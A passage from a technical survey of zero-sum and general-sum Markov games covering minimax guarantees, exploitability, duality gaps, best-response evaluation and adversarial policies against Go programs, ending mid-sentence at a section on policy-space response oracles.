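The Big Match is also hard for a learner who discounts but isn't sure of the discount factor. With payoffs scaled by 1 − γ, the game's value is ½ for every γ, and the optimal stationary policy stops with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) at each step, which is 1/11 at γ = 0.9 and 1/101 at γ = 0.99. If the true factor is 0.99 and the learner uses the policy for 0.9, an opponent who always plays left limits the learner's payoff to about 0.09. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, proves that every finite zero-sum game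 has policies that remain nearly optimal across a small range of time preferences, but these policies may need memory.

Finding the long-run value can also be hard. In a mean-payoff game, the players take turns, nothing is random, and the learner maximizes its average reward. Each player has an optimal deterministic stationary policy, but a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one was still unknown in October 2026. That month, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gave methods that run in polynomial time when the payoffs have small random perturbations. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint from September with a quasipolynomial algorithm, whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The paper itself shows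 that knowing the value of such a game doesn't make it easier to find a policy that achieves it.

### Games that are not zero-sum

When the opponent's reward isn't the negative of the learner's, the game is general-sum. Fink proved in 1964 that every finite discounted general-sum game has an equilibrium in stationary policies. Deng and colleagues give another proof, based on a function that changes the players' policies by raising the probability of actions that would do better than the current policy. Policies that the function leaves unchanged form an equilibrium, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such policies exist.

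Different equilibria can now have different values, however. Garrido-Merchán uses a game with one state in which both players receive the same payoff:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Learner plays 2 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Learner plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The game has equilibria where both players choose 1, both choose 2 or both choose 3, worth 10, 6 and 4. They aren't interchangeable, because a learner aiming for the 10 and a partner aiming for the 6 both get −20. While the partner is still learning and acts at random, action 3 has the best average payoff, 1.33, so two players who learn independently can settle on the worst of the three equilibria. Against a hostile partner, the most the learner can guarantee is 0, by playing 3. A general-sum game may therefore have no single Nash value, and the guaranteed value can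 be lower than the value of every equilibrium.

Equilibrium payoffs under long-run averages can differ from those under discounting, even when players are very patient. Thuijsman describes a general-sum game in which every discounted equilibrium gives the two players ½ and ⅔, however patient they are. Under long-run averages, the equilibrium payoffs lie between the pairs (½, 1) and (⅔, ⅔). According to Neyman, a 2000 result by Vieille shows that approximate long-run equilibria exist in all finite two-player games, but whether they exist in finite games with any number of players is still an open question.

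Stationary equilibria of general-sum games are also hard to compute. Deng and colleagues prove that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium that holds at every state is PPAD-complete. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but there may be no fast way to find it, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give one for every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with one state is PPAD-complete too, so finding the approximate stationary equilibrium is no harder, up to a polynomial factor.

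Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker solution than Nash equilibrium, but it isn't much easier to compute in Markov games. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal may coordinate the players' actions, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. Linear programming finds one easily when the game has only one state. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that stationary equilibria of this kind that hold at every state are PPAD-hard to find, even approximately, in two-player, turn-based games with a fixed discount factor. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves the problem PPAD-complete even when only one player controls which state comes next and each player has only two actions.

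## Why a minimax policy guarantees a floor, and what the guarantee assumes

In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium inequalities imply that a minimax policy has an expected return of at least V* against any opponent. A policy's floor is the lowest expected return that any opponent can hold it to, so the floor of a minimax policy is V*. A longer proof that builds up the floor one state at a time makes it easier to see where each assumption is needed.

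### The proof, one state at a time

Let μ* be the learner policy that comes out of backward induction, which plays an optimal mixture in the matrix game at every state. Write Q*(s, a, b) for an entry of that matrix, the reward r(s, a, b) plus the average of V*(s′) over the next states. By the minimax theorem, for every state s and every opponent action b,

Σ over a of μ*(a | s) · Q*(s, a, b) ≥ V*(s).

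For instance, in s1 of the two-stage game, the left side is 1 against L or R and 2 against M, and V*(s1) is 1.

The inequality extends to the whole game by backward induction. No rewards follow the last step, so there the inequality is already a lower bound on the learner's expected reward. Now suppose that the learner's expected total reward from step h + 1 onwards is at least V*(s′) after every history that ends in state s′. At step h, in state s, the opponent can choose b with any probabilities, based on the full history. For each pair of actions (a, b), the learner's expected total reward from step h onwards is at least Q*(s, a, b). Averaged over the learner's draw of a, this is at least V*(s) for every b, and therefore for every mixture of b's. So the claim also holds at step h and, by induction, at the first step.

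The last average is valid only if the learner's action has the probabilities μ*(a | s) whatever b is, so the opponent must choose b without knowing which action the learner drew.

A discounted game has no last step, but we can apply the inequality n times in a row. The expected sum of the first n discounted rewards and γⁿ times the value of the state reached is then at least V*(s). If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, the true return differs from this sum by at most γⁿ · 2M/(1 − γ). That error vanishes as n grows, so the expected return is at least V*(s). Thuijsman's *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games* (1992) states this step as a lemma for pairs of stationary policies. Under long-run averages, no discount factor shrinks the error, and in the Big Match the learner can guarantee amounts arbitrarily close to the value but not the value itself.

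### The opponent's side of the problem

Just as fixing the opponent's policy turns the learner's problem into an MDP, fixing the learner's policy turns the opponent's problem into one. Once the learner commits to μ*, its action probabilities in each state are part of the environment, and the opponent faces an MDP in which it tries to minimize the learner's return. By the classical result on MDPs, some deterministic Markov policy does this as well as any policy with memory. Knowing the history doesn't help the opponent because, given the current state, the learner's past actions carry no information about its next action.

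It is therefore enough to check μ* against the opponent's deterministic plans. In the two-stage game, only four of these differ in what the learner receives:

| Opponent | Learner's return under μ* | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| L, then l | 3 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| L, then r | 6 with probability 1/6, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| R | 2 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| M | 3 or 1 with equal probability | 2 |

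Every other opponent policy produces an average of these rows, so none holds the learner below 1.

### Many episodes against an adaptive opponent

The floor holds against any policy an adaptive opponent chooses for episode k, whatever it has seen in episodes 1 to k − 1. The learner's expected return in episode k, given everything that happened before, is therefore at least V*, and the expected total over K episodes is at least K·V*. In *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), an adversary also picks the starting state of each episode, so the guaranteed total is the sum of the values of those states.

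The guarantee requires the learner to draw its actions afresh every time. If it uses the right probabilities but draws one plan before the first episode and repeats it, it still expects at least 1 from the first episode of the two-stage game. After that, the opponent knows whether the plan starts with A or B, answers with R or L respectively, and holds the learner to 0 in every later episode.

Switching between minimax policies from one episode to the next preserves the floor, because each policy guarantees it, but switching within an episode can lose it. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, warns that a program that recomputes an optimal policy at each move and always acts on the latest one may be highly exploitable. The problem can arise even without an opponent. Suppose a learner goes left or right, and in either place can then take a reward of 1 or 0. One optimal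 policy goes left and takes 1 there, but would take 0 on the right. Another goes right and takes 1 there, but would take 0 on the left. A program that follows the first policy at the start and the second afterwards goes left and takes 0.

This can't happen if both policies play an optimal mixture in the matrix game at every state, including states they are never expected to reach. Thuijsman cites a 1980 result by Vrieze and Tijs for discounted games, showing that the learner can then freely combine the mixtures for different states.

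If a game's value favours one side, the players can alternate roles. A player with a minimax policy for both roles gets at least V* in one and at least −V* in the other. As Schmid notes, this player can't lose on average, whoever the opponent is.

### Expected return and realised return

The floor applies to expected return, so the return in a single episode can fall below it. In the two-stage game, the minimax learner gets nothing with probability 5/6 against an opponent who plays L and then r, and with probability 1/2 against one who plays R. Its expected return is 1 against both, so an opponent can change the spread of returns without lowering their average.

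Over many episodes the spread matters less. Suppose every return lies between 0 and H, and let mₖ be the expected return in episode k given all earlier episodes. The difference between the actual return and mₖ averages zero, whatever happened before. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound for sums of such differences, puts the chance that K of them add up to less than −t at no more than exp(−2t²/(K·H²)). Every mₖ is at least V*. Setting the bound equal to δ and solving for t shows that the total falls short of K·V* by more than

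H · √(K · ln(1/δ) / 2)

with probability at most δ.

Returns in the two-stage game go up to 6, so H in this formula is 6. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 episodes, the formula gives a shortfall allowance of 232, so the learner collects at least 768 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Over 100,000 episodes the allowance is 2,322, or about 0.023 per episode. For fewer than 54 episodes it exceeds K·V*, and the bound is useless. The bound is also conservative when the opponent always plays L and then r. The total over 1,000 episodes then has a standard deviation of about 71, so the shortfall exceeded with 5 per cent probability is about 116. However, the bound also covers opponents who vary their play according to the score.

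The number of episodes has to be fixed in advance for the floor to apply to the learner's expected average. Suppose the opponent always plays R, leaves after the first episode if the learner got 0, and otherwise stays for 99 more. The learner's average is then 0 or about 1.01 with equal probability, so its expected average is about 0.5. Its expected total still equals the expected number of episodes times V*, since both are 50.5.

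### The draw has to stay private

The opponent may know the game, the learner's policy and even the learner's program. Liu, Luo and colleagues let their opponent know all of this and hide only the learner's random draws.

If the opponent sees the learner's action before choosing its own, the value of the two-stage game drops from 1 to 0, because in both s1 and s2 the opponent has a reply to each action that leaves the learner with 0. The value also drops to 0 if the opponent sees the learner's action in only one of the two states. For example, if it sees the action only in s2, it always plays L in s1, and the learner gets 0 immediately if it plays B and 0 one step later if it plays A.

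An occasional leak lowers the floor in proportion to how often it happens. If the opponent sees the action in s1 in one episode out of ten, and the learner can't tell when, the minimax policy earns 0 in those episodes and at least 1 on average in the others, so its floor is 0.9.

The Nash value depends on what each player sees before acting. Liu, Luo and colleagues point out that Appel and Kosoy (2025) let the opponent react to the learner's current action when defining the value. This makes the value smaller, so it is a weaker benchmark than the value of the simultaneous-move game.

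The learner also needs enough randomness. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (2011) shows that if a player has fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits for n rounds of matching pennies, the opponent can win at least γ per round on average. Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, not the discount factor. If the player has fewer than 80 bits for 100 rounds, the opponent can win at least 20 in total on average. The opponent lists every sequence of actions the bits could produce, crosses out those that don't fit the play so far, and bets on whichever next action appears in more of the remaining sequences. When the sequences split evenly, the bet gains nothing on average, but the list halves, so with too few bits this can happen only a limited number of times.

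Most opponents can't list 2⁸⁰ sequences, so the practical risk depends on the opponent's computing power. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), a player can stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient opponent can tell from true randomness. If they don't exist, *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) proves that an efficient opponent can exploit any player who uses too little randomness in a repeated zero-sum game. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) studies how much a player can guarantee with limited randomness, including when the opponent imperfectly observes the random source.

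### The model has to be right

The proof for μ* covers only the opponent actions in the model. Suppose the opponent has another action in s1 that the model omits, and this action ends the game with a payoff of 0 whatever the learner does. The opponent can play it every time, so the floor falls from 1 to 0.

A missing opponent action lowers the floor only if the learner's mixture gets a payoff below V* against it. If the model had left out M, the learner would have computed the same policy, and its payoff against M would still have been 2. Leaving out one of the learner's own actions never lowers the floor of the policy the learner computes, although the true V* may be higher.

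Small errors in the numbers do limited damage, but the damage builds up with the length of the game. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model's rewards are off by at most ε, and that for each state and pair of actions the model puts at most a share η of the probability on the wrong next states. Reward errors change the return by at most Hε. A misplaced share η at step h changes it by at most η times what is still to be earned, H − h, and over all steps this adds up to ηH(H − 1)/2. The model's prediction for any pair of policies is therefore off by at most

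Δ = Hε + ηH(H − 1)/2.

This also holds when the opponent uses memory. A policy that is minimax in the model has a floor in the true game of at least the model's value minus Δ. The model's value is within Δ of V*, so the floor is at least V* − 2Δ. With ε and η both 0.01, Δ is 0.55 for a 10-step game and 12.75 for a 50-step game, where it is about a quarter of the largest possible return.

In the two-stage game, suppose that playing A against L leads to s2 only 90 per cent of the time and otherwise ends the game with a payoff of 0. The old policy now earns 0.9 against L, so its floor is 0.9 instead of the predicted 1. The best possible floor in the true game is about 0.947, which the learner gets by playing A about 52.6 per cent of the time.

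A learner who knows roughly how wrong its transitions may be can prepare for this. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, define a robust minimax value by letting nature choose the transitions as a second adversary, within a fixed distance of the model. The matrix entry at each state becomes

r(s, a, b) + min over allowed P of Σ over s′ of P(s′) · V(s′).

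The same induction applies, and the resulting floor holds for every set of transitions within that distance. If a tenth of the probability can shift away from the model's transitions in the two-stage game, the robust policy plays A 52.6 per cent of the time. If the original model is in fact correct, this policy's floor is 0.947, which is 0.053 lower than the ordinary minimax policy's. Zhou and Wei caution that the game stops being zero-sum if each player separately prepares for the transitions that are worst for itself.

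### States the learner cannot see

The minimax policy's mixture depends on the state, so the learner has to know which state it is in. Suppose that A against L leads with equal probability to s2 or to a copy of s2 with the labels U and D swapped, and that only the opponent can tell them apart. Both states are worth 2 if the learner can tell which one it is in. If it can't, and it plays U with probability 2/3 as before, the opponent can hold it to 2 in s2 and to 1 in the copy, an average of 1.5. No other mixture does better. The old policy's floor for the whole game drops to 0.75, and the best possible floor is 6/7, or about 0.86.

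A minimax policy still exists when players have private information, as in poker, and its floor still holds at the start of the game, but it may not hold later. *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974) gives an example with one card, which is high or low with equal probability and which only the opponent sees. The opponent can drop out for 0 or raise. (It also has a smaller raise, which it never makes at equilibrium.) After a raise, the learner can fold and lose 1, or call, which loses 3 against a high card and wins 2 against a low one. The learner's minimax policy is to fold two thirds of the time, and its floor is an expected payoff of −5/6.

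At equilibrium the opponent always raises with a high card and raises two thirds of the time with a low one, so the learner expects to lose 1 after a raise whether it folds or calls. If the opponent instead raises only with high cards, the minimax policy loses 5/3 on average after a raise, while folding would lose only 1. The expected loss over the whole game is still 5/6, because the opponent now raises only half the time and half of 5/3 is 5/6. The minimax policy therefore guarantees an expected loss of at most 5/6 before the deal, but once the learner has seen a raise, the guarantee weakens to at most 5/3.

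Ponssard wrote this example to restate an argument from Aumann and Maschler's *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972), which questioned whether minimax is satisfactory for games with several moves. The objection doesn't affect Markov games with visible states, because the inequality for μ* holds at every state and after every history. The learner therefore never reaches a point where switching policies would improve its guarantee.

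### The opponent's motives do not matter

The proof doesn't use the opponent's reward, so the learner's floor is the same whether the opponent wants to hurt it, plays at random, makes mistakes or has goals of its own. The opponent's behavior does affect how much more than V* the learner earns.

The floor also covers several opponents. Liu, Luo and colleagues note that the learner can treat all the other players as a single opponent who picks a joint action. The resulting floor may be lower than necessary, because it allows for opponents who secretly coordinate their random choices, and real opponents may have no private channel for this. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, in its second model, considers a team without such a channel, whose only shared secret is the part of past play that its adversary did not observe.

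In a general-sum game, the learner can therefore compute a floor by ignoring the opponent's payoffs and solving the game as if it were zero-sum. The value of that game is the learner's security level, the most it can guarantee. Every Nash equilibrium gives the learner at least this much. The learner's equilibrium policy is a best response, so it does at least as well against the equilibrium opponent as the security policy, which guarantees the security level against any opponent. Thuijsman gives the argument for stochastic games and adds that the opponent always has a policy that holds the learner to its security level, or arbitrarily close to it. Threats of such punishment can therefore support equilibria in repeated games, provided that the threatened player believes them.

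### Equilibrium policies without a floor

An equilibrium may pay the learner at least its security level while the learner's equilibrium policy guarantees much less. The following game has one state and one step, and each cell gives the learner's payoff and then the opponent's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |

No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium, because one player would always gain by switching. If the learner plays T with probability t, the opponent's expected payoff is 3(1 − t) from Left and t from Right, which are equal at t = 3/4. The learner is indifferent between T and B when the opponent plays Left half the time. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the learner plays T with probability 3/4 and the opponent plays Left with probability 1/2. The expected payoffs are 1/2 for the learner and 3/4 for the opponent.

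The learner's equilibrium policy earns 3/4 against Left but 1/4 against Right, so its floor is 1/4. Playing T and B with equal probability earns 1/2 against either column, which guarantees the learner its equilibrium payoff of 1/2.

In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best responses are the replies that minimize the learner's return, so the learner's equilibrium return is also its worst case. In this game, the opponent maximizes only its own payoff. When the learner plays T with probability 3/4, Left and Right both give the opponent an expected payoff of 3/4. The opponent can therefore switch permanently to Right and halve the learner's return without lowering its own payoff, making a mistake, or intending harm.

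Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, finds the same pattern in a routing problem. Two senders each choose between a fast line and a slow line. A sender who has a line alone earns 1 on the fast line or, for example, 0.8 on the slow line, and sharing a line halves its value. In the mixed equilibrium, each sender uses the fast line two thirds of the time and earns 2/3, but this policy guarantees only 0.6. Using the fast line four ninths of the time guarantees 2/3.

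This agreement between security level and equilibrium payoff is common in two-by-two games. Tennenholtz proves that the two are equal whenever the security policy mixes both actions, neither player has a dominated action, and neither player gets the same payoff from both actions against any one opposing action. If the learner's payoffs are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the security level and the equilibrium payoff both equal (ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d). At equilibrium, the opponent's mixture must make the learner indifferent between its actions, and that same mixture would hold the learner to its security level.

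The result doesn't extend to every game. In the three-action coordination game with equilibria worth 10, 6 and 4, the learner could guarantee only 0. Tennenholtz also shows that in a version of the routing problem with many senders, a sender can guarantee 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff.

### Which policy to play

In the T and B game, the learner must choose between an equilibrium policy with a floor of 1/4 and a security policy that guarantees the equilibrium payoff. John Harsanyi called such games unprofitable, because neither player gains more from equilibrium play than it could secure alone, and argued that rational players should use their security policies. Aumann and Maschler discussed an equivalent game in 1972. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) reports that they didn't know what to recommend but thought the security policies seemed preferable. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking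 to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) reports that Aumann was firmer in 1985, when he found it hard to see why players in such a game would use their equilibrium strategies.

The case for the security policy is strong if the learner knows nothing about the opponent. Every learner policy earns 1/2 against the equilibrium opponent, so the learner loses nothing against that opponent by using the security policy. The equilibrium policy does better than the security policy only if the opponent plays Left more than half the time, and does worse if the opponent plays Left less than half the time.

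The two players' security policies don't form an equilibrium in this game. The opponent's security policy plays Left a quarter of the time, which guarantees it 3/4. A learner who expected this would play B and earn 3/4 instead of 1/2. An opponent who expected the learner to mix equally would play Left and earn 3/2. Once either player can predict the other, it has a reason to abandon its security policy. The equilibrium is the only pair of policies that neither player would have a reason to abandon. Experiments haven't settled what people do. Hargreaves Heap and Seven cite a 2002 study by Morgan and Sefton whose subjects sometimes leaned towards security and sometimes towards equilibrium.

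Both sides of that debate assume that the two policies give the same payoff. In a three-by-three game that Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct, each player gets 5.75 at the unique equilibrium. The equilibrium policy guarantees only 2.5, while the security policy guarantees 5.5. If both players choose the security policy, they get 6.125 each, more than at equilibrium.

Security policies also have a weakness, which Ismail shows by changing the T and B game. Multiplying every payoff by 4 and adding 1 keeps the same equilibrium, which now gives the learner 3 and the opponent 4. Each player then gets a third action that gives it 0 whatever the other does, and leaves the other player with a small loss, −ε, if the other chose one of the original actions. The old equilibrium remains, because a player who switched to the new action would get 0 instead of 3 or 4. But the most that either player can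 now guarantee is 0, by choosing the new action. The learner's security level falls from 3 to 0 because of an action that would reduce the opponent's own equilibrium payoff from 4 to 0.

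## Exploitability: measuring how far a policy falls short of the guarantee

A policy's exploitability is the amount by which its floor lies below V*:

exploitability of μ = V* − min over ν of V(μ, ν)

The minimum is over all opponent policies, so exploitability depends on the game and the policy μ but not on which opponent the learner faces. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when μ is a minimax policy.

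In the two-stage game, V* is 1. Suppose the learner always takes 3 in s3. If it plays A and then U, an opponent who plays R limits its payoff to 0, so its floor is 0 and its exploitability is 1. No policy in this game can have a higher exploitability, because the learner never receives less than 0.

Suppose the learner chooses uniformly at random in s1 and s2. In s2 it averages 1.5 against l and 3 against r, so a worst-case opponent picks l. In s1 the learner then averages 0.75 against L, 1 against R and 2 against M, so its floor is 0.75 and its exploitability is 0.25. The entire shortfall comes from s2, since equal odds are optimal in s1. Choosing uniformly in s2 makes that state worth 1.5 instead of 2, and play reaches it half the time if the opponent chooses L.

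The less exploitable policy doesn't always earn more. Against an opponent who plays L then l, playing A then U earns four times as much as the random policy, even though it is more exploitable.

### The duality gap

An opponent's policy can be exploitable too. Its exploitability is V†(ν) − V*, the amount by which the learner's best response beats the minimax value. The duality gap of a pair of policies is the sum of the two exploitabilities:

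gap(μ, ν) = [V†(ν) − V*] + [V* − min over ν′ of V(μ, ν′)] = V†(ν) − min over ν′ of V(μ, ν′)

V* cancels, so we can compute the gap without knowing the value of the game. We only need a best response to each policy, which for Markov policies means solving two MDPs. Bai and colleagues call a pair of policies an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium if its gap is at most ε. Neither bracket can be negative, so each policy in such a pair has exploitability at most ε. V* also lies between the two best-response returns.

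For example, suppose the learner plays the random policy above and the opponent chooses uniformly at random everywhere. The best response to the opponent earns 2 and the learner's floor is 0.75, so the gap is 1.25. From these values we know that V* lies between 0.75 and 2, but not how much of the gap comes from each player. Once we also know that V* is 1, we can attribute 0.25 to the learner and 1 to the opponent.

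Published exploitability figures follow different conventions. NashConv adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, and in a two-player zero-sum game it equals the duality gap. Schmid defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, which gives 0.625 for the pair above. In a general-sum game, a NashConv of zero still identifies an equilibrium, but it does not measure the policies' floors. In the T and B game, for example, the learner's equilibrium policy has a lower floor than its security policy.

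### Exact best responses

To measure a policy's exploitability, we fix the policy, find the opponent's best response, and compute the learner's expected return against it. If the policy is Markov, the opponent faces an MDP, which is easier to solve than finding a minimax policy because there is no matrix game to solve at each state.

The best response must be computed in the game itself, under its actual rules. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns its own model of a game, but the paper's evaluation computes best responses in the true game, with the true probability of every chance event. The evaluation treats simultaneous moves as consecutive and hides the first move from the player who moves second. If that player could see the first move, even the minimax policy of the two-stage game would appear to have a floor of 0 and an exploitability of 1.

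In games with private information, such as poker, a best response must use the same action in all situations the player can't tell apart. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) finds exact best responses in such games by linear programming. The variables are the probabilities of the player's own sequences of actions, because the expected return is linear in them.

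Exact measurement is possible even in some very large games. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, reported a policy that they had computed on 200 machines over 68.5 days. They then computed its exact worst case, a calculation that researchers had long thought infeasible for a game of this size. The exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the unit of stakes.)

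"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" uses a threshold of one thousandth of a big blind per hand for calling the game essentially solved. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of one hand is about 5 big blinds, so the average over that lifetime has a standard error of about 0.00064 big blinds. An opponent who plays the perfect counter-strategy throughout and wins 0.001 big blinds per hand on average still has about a one-in-20 chance of being behind at the end.

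The value of this game was unknown beforehand, but the policy's worst-case results in the two seats showed that the dealer's value lies between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The width of that interval is the duality gap, and half of that width is the reported exploitability, up to rounding.

### Trained best responses

When a game is too large for an exact calculation, researchers usually freeze the policy and train an opponent, called an exploiter, against it by reinforcement learning. The policy's worst-case return is the minimum over all opponents, so its return against this one opponent is at least that high, and V* minus that return is a lower bound on exploitability. If the exploiter succeeds, the policy is exploitable by at least that much, apart from sampling error. If it fails, the policy may be sound or the exploiter may have been poorly trained.

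A poorly trained exploiter can make a policy look less exploitable than it is, even in the two-stage game. Suppose an exploiter starts by choosing at random and trains against the learner that plays randomly in s1 and s2. The learner earns 1 against R. Against L it earns ½ · 2.25 = 1.125 while the exploiter still picks l and r with equal odds, so R looks better to the exploiter. If the exploiter settles on R before it learns to choose l in s2, the learner's measured floor is 1 and its measured exploitability is 0, although its true exploitability is 0.25.

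Recent work tries to reduce this risk in several ways. *NashPG* (2025) computes exact best responses in small games. In larger ones, it trains an exploiter from scratch at each evaluation, using 10,000 updates of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which deals with games of many players, trains three exploiters by different methods, scores each over 1,000 episodes, and reports the strongest result, stating that it is a lower bound. Picking the highest of three noisy averages tends to overstate the result slightly, which scoring the winner again on new episodes would correct.

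A best response can also depend on the player's position. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests Solly, a program that plays the bidding game Liar's Poker, by training a separate exploiter for each place in the bidding order. Against a version of Solly trained for only 10,000 steps, the exploiters earned about 1.0 per round.

Policies with memory are harder to test. Bai and colleagues prove that learning a best response to such a policy, when it is unknown, can be as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution. An exploiter's failure to find a weakness in a policy with memory is therefore weak evidence that the policy is safe.

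### Littman's challengers

Littman used Q-learning to train the challengers in his soccer experiment as best responses to four policies, the champions. Minimax-Q had produced two of the champions and ordinary Q-learning the other two. In each pair, one had trained against random play and the other against a learner using the same algorithm.

| Champion | Completed games | Games won against its challenger | Average score, counting draws |
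|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 4,300 | 35.0% | −0.09 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 4,400 | 37.5% | −0.08 |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 5,500 | 0.0% | −0.35 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 1,200 | 0.0% | −0.11 |

The game is symmetric, so a minimax policy breaks even against its strongest challenger. The minimax-Q policies fall short of this by at least 15 and 12.5 percentage points in share of games won, and the Q-learning policies by the full 50. Littman says the Q-learning policies fail largely because they are deterministic.

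These percentages leave out draws. Littman ended each game in a draw with probability 0.1 at every step, so each test of 100,000 steps should contain about 10,000 draws. The last column includes them, counting a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. On this measure, the Q-learning policy trained against another Q-learner comes close to the minimax-Q policies. It never scores against its challenger, but it rarely concedes either. Exploitability depends on the payoff, so this policy's weakness looks total when draws are left out and modest when they are included.

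Littman's challengers may not have found the worst case, so the true exploitabilities could be higher than these figures. The game has only 760 combinations of player positions and ball possession, so an exact best response would now be easy to compute.

### Why win rates do not bound exploitability

A policy's floor is at most its worst return against a set of test opponents, which is at most its average return against them, so good test results don't prove that the floor is high. Suppose nine out of ten opponents in the two-stage game play L then l, and the tenth plays R. Playing A then U averages 2.7 against them, nearly three times V*, although its exploitability is as high as the game allows.

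Adding more opponents may not help. Suppose the opponent makes 20 yes-or-no choices in a game and the learner loses only to one exact sequence. An opponent who chooses at random finds that sequence about once in a million games. The learner will probably win all of 100,000 test games against such opponents, but an opponent who knows the sequence wins every time.

Testing against an equilibrium opponent can also miss a weakness. In the two-stage game, A then U earns 1 against the opponent's equilibrium policy, the same as the minimax policy does. This can happen because an equilibrium policy protects the opponent and, unlike a best response, isn't chosen to exploit the faults of a particular policy.

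Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, note that head-to-head matches and Elo ratings (a scale of playing strength based on match results) measure strength only relative to the chosen opponents. For Connect Four and a small version of the board game Hex, they use perfect solvers instead and count how often a program ends a game with a worse result than its opening position allows. This standard is absolute, but it doesn't measure exploitability. The Hex solver, for instance, picks an arbitrary move when all its moves lose, whereas a best response would pick the one most likely to lead this program into a mistake.

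Exploitability doesn't measure general strength. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the same exploitability, though the strong program would beat almost everyone. A player may also deliberately accept some exploitability to earn more from a weak opponent.

### Go programs and their adversaries

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, so a Go policy's exploitability cannot be measured exactly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze KataGo and trained each adversary on games against it, using only the adversary's moves as training data. When looking ahead, the adversary predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to its weights.

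Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute. They then barred KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. A second round of training produced a different attack, in which the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. With about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, this adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search.

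Search did not remove the weakness. At 4,096 visits per move (roughly the number of positions examined), KataGo plays far above the best humans, yet the adversary beat the unpatched program in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

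If both sides take each colour equally often, a minimax policy wins at least half its games on average. KataGo won 2.7 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability at that setting was at least about 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

From December 2022, KataGo's official training started 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions typical of the ring attack. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a later network that used 32 visits. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

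Later defences also failed against newly trained adversaries. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three of them:

| Defence | Visits per move | Games the new adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| More practice on attack positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

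In the nine-round defence, the program learned to beat each adversary in turn and kept beating the earlier ones, but it remained vulnerable to new attacks. A separate adversary, which had never played the earlier versions of the program and was trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's training compute, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

An adversary that wins 42 or 47 per cent of its games doesn't by itself prove that exploitability is above zero, because a minimax policy may also lose up to half its games. The results still point to a weakness, since an adversary that loses to amateurs shouldn't win nearly half its games against a superhuman program. An exploiter that combined strong ordinary play with the ring attack would presumably win more.

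The fall from 97 to 56 per cent doesn't measure how much exploitability the defences removed, because each figure comes from a different adversary. The evidence better supports the finding that successful attacks came to require more computation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program practises mainly against copies of itself and may never meet the positions that would expose its errors.

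### Using best responses to lower exploitability

Best responses can also supply the practice opponents that self-play lacks. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is a method that keeps a set of policies, a population, for each player. In each round it

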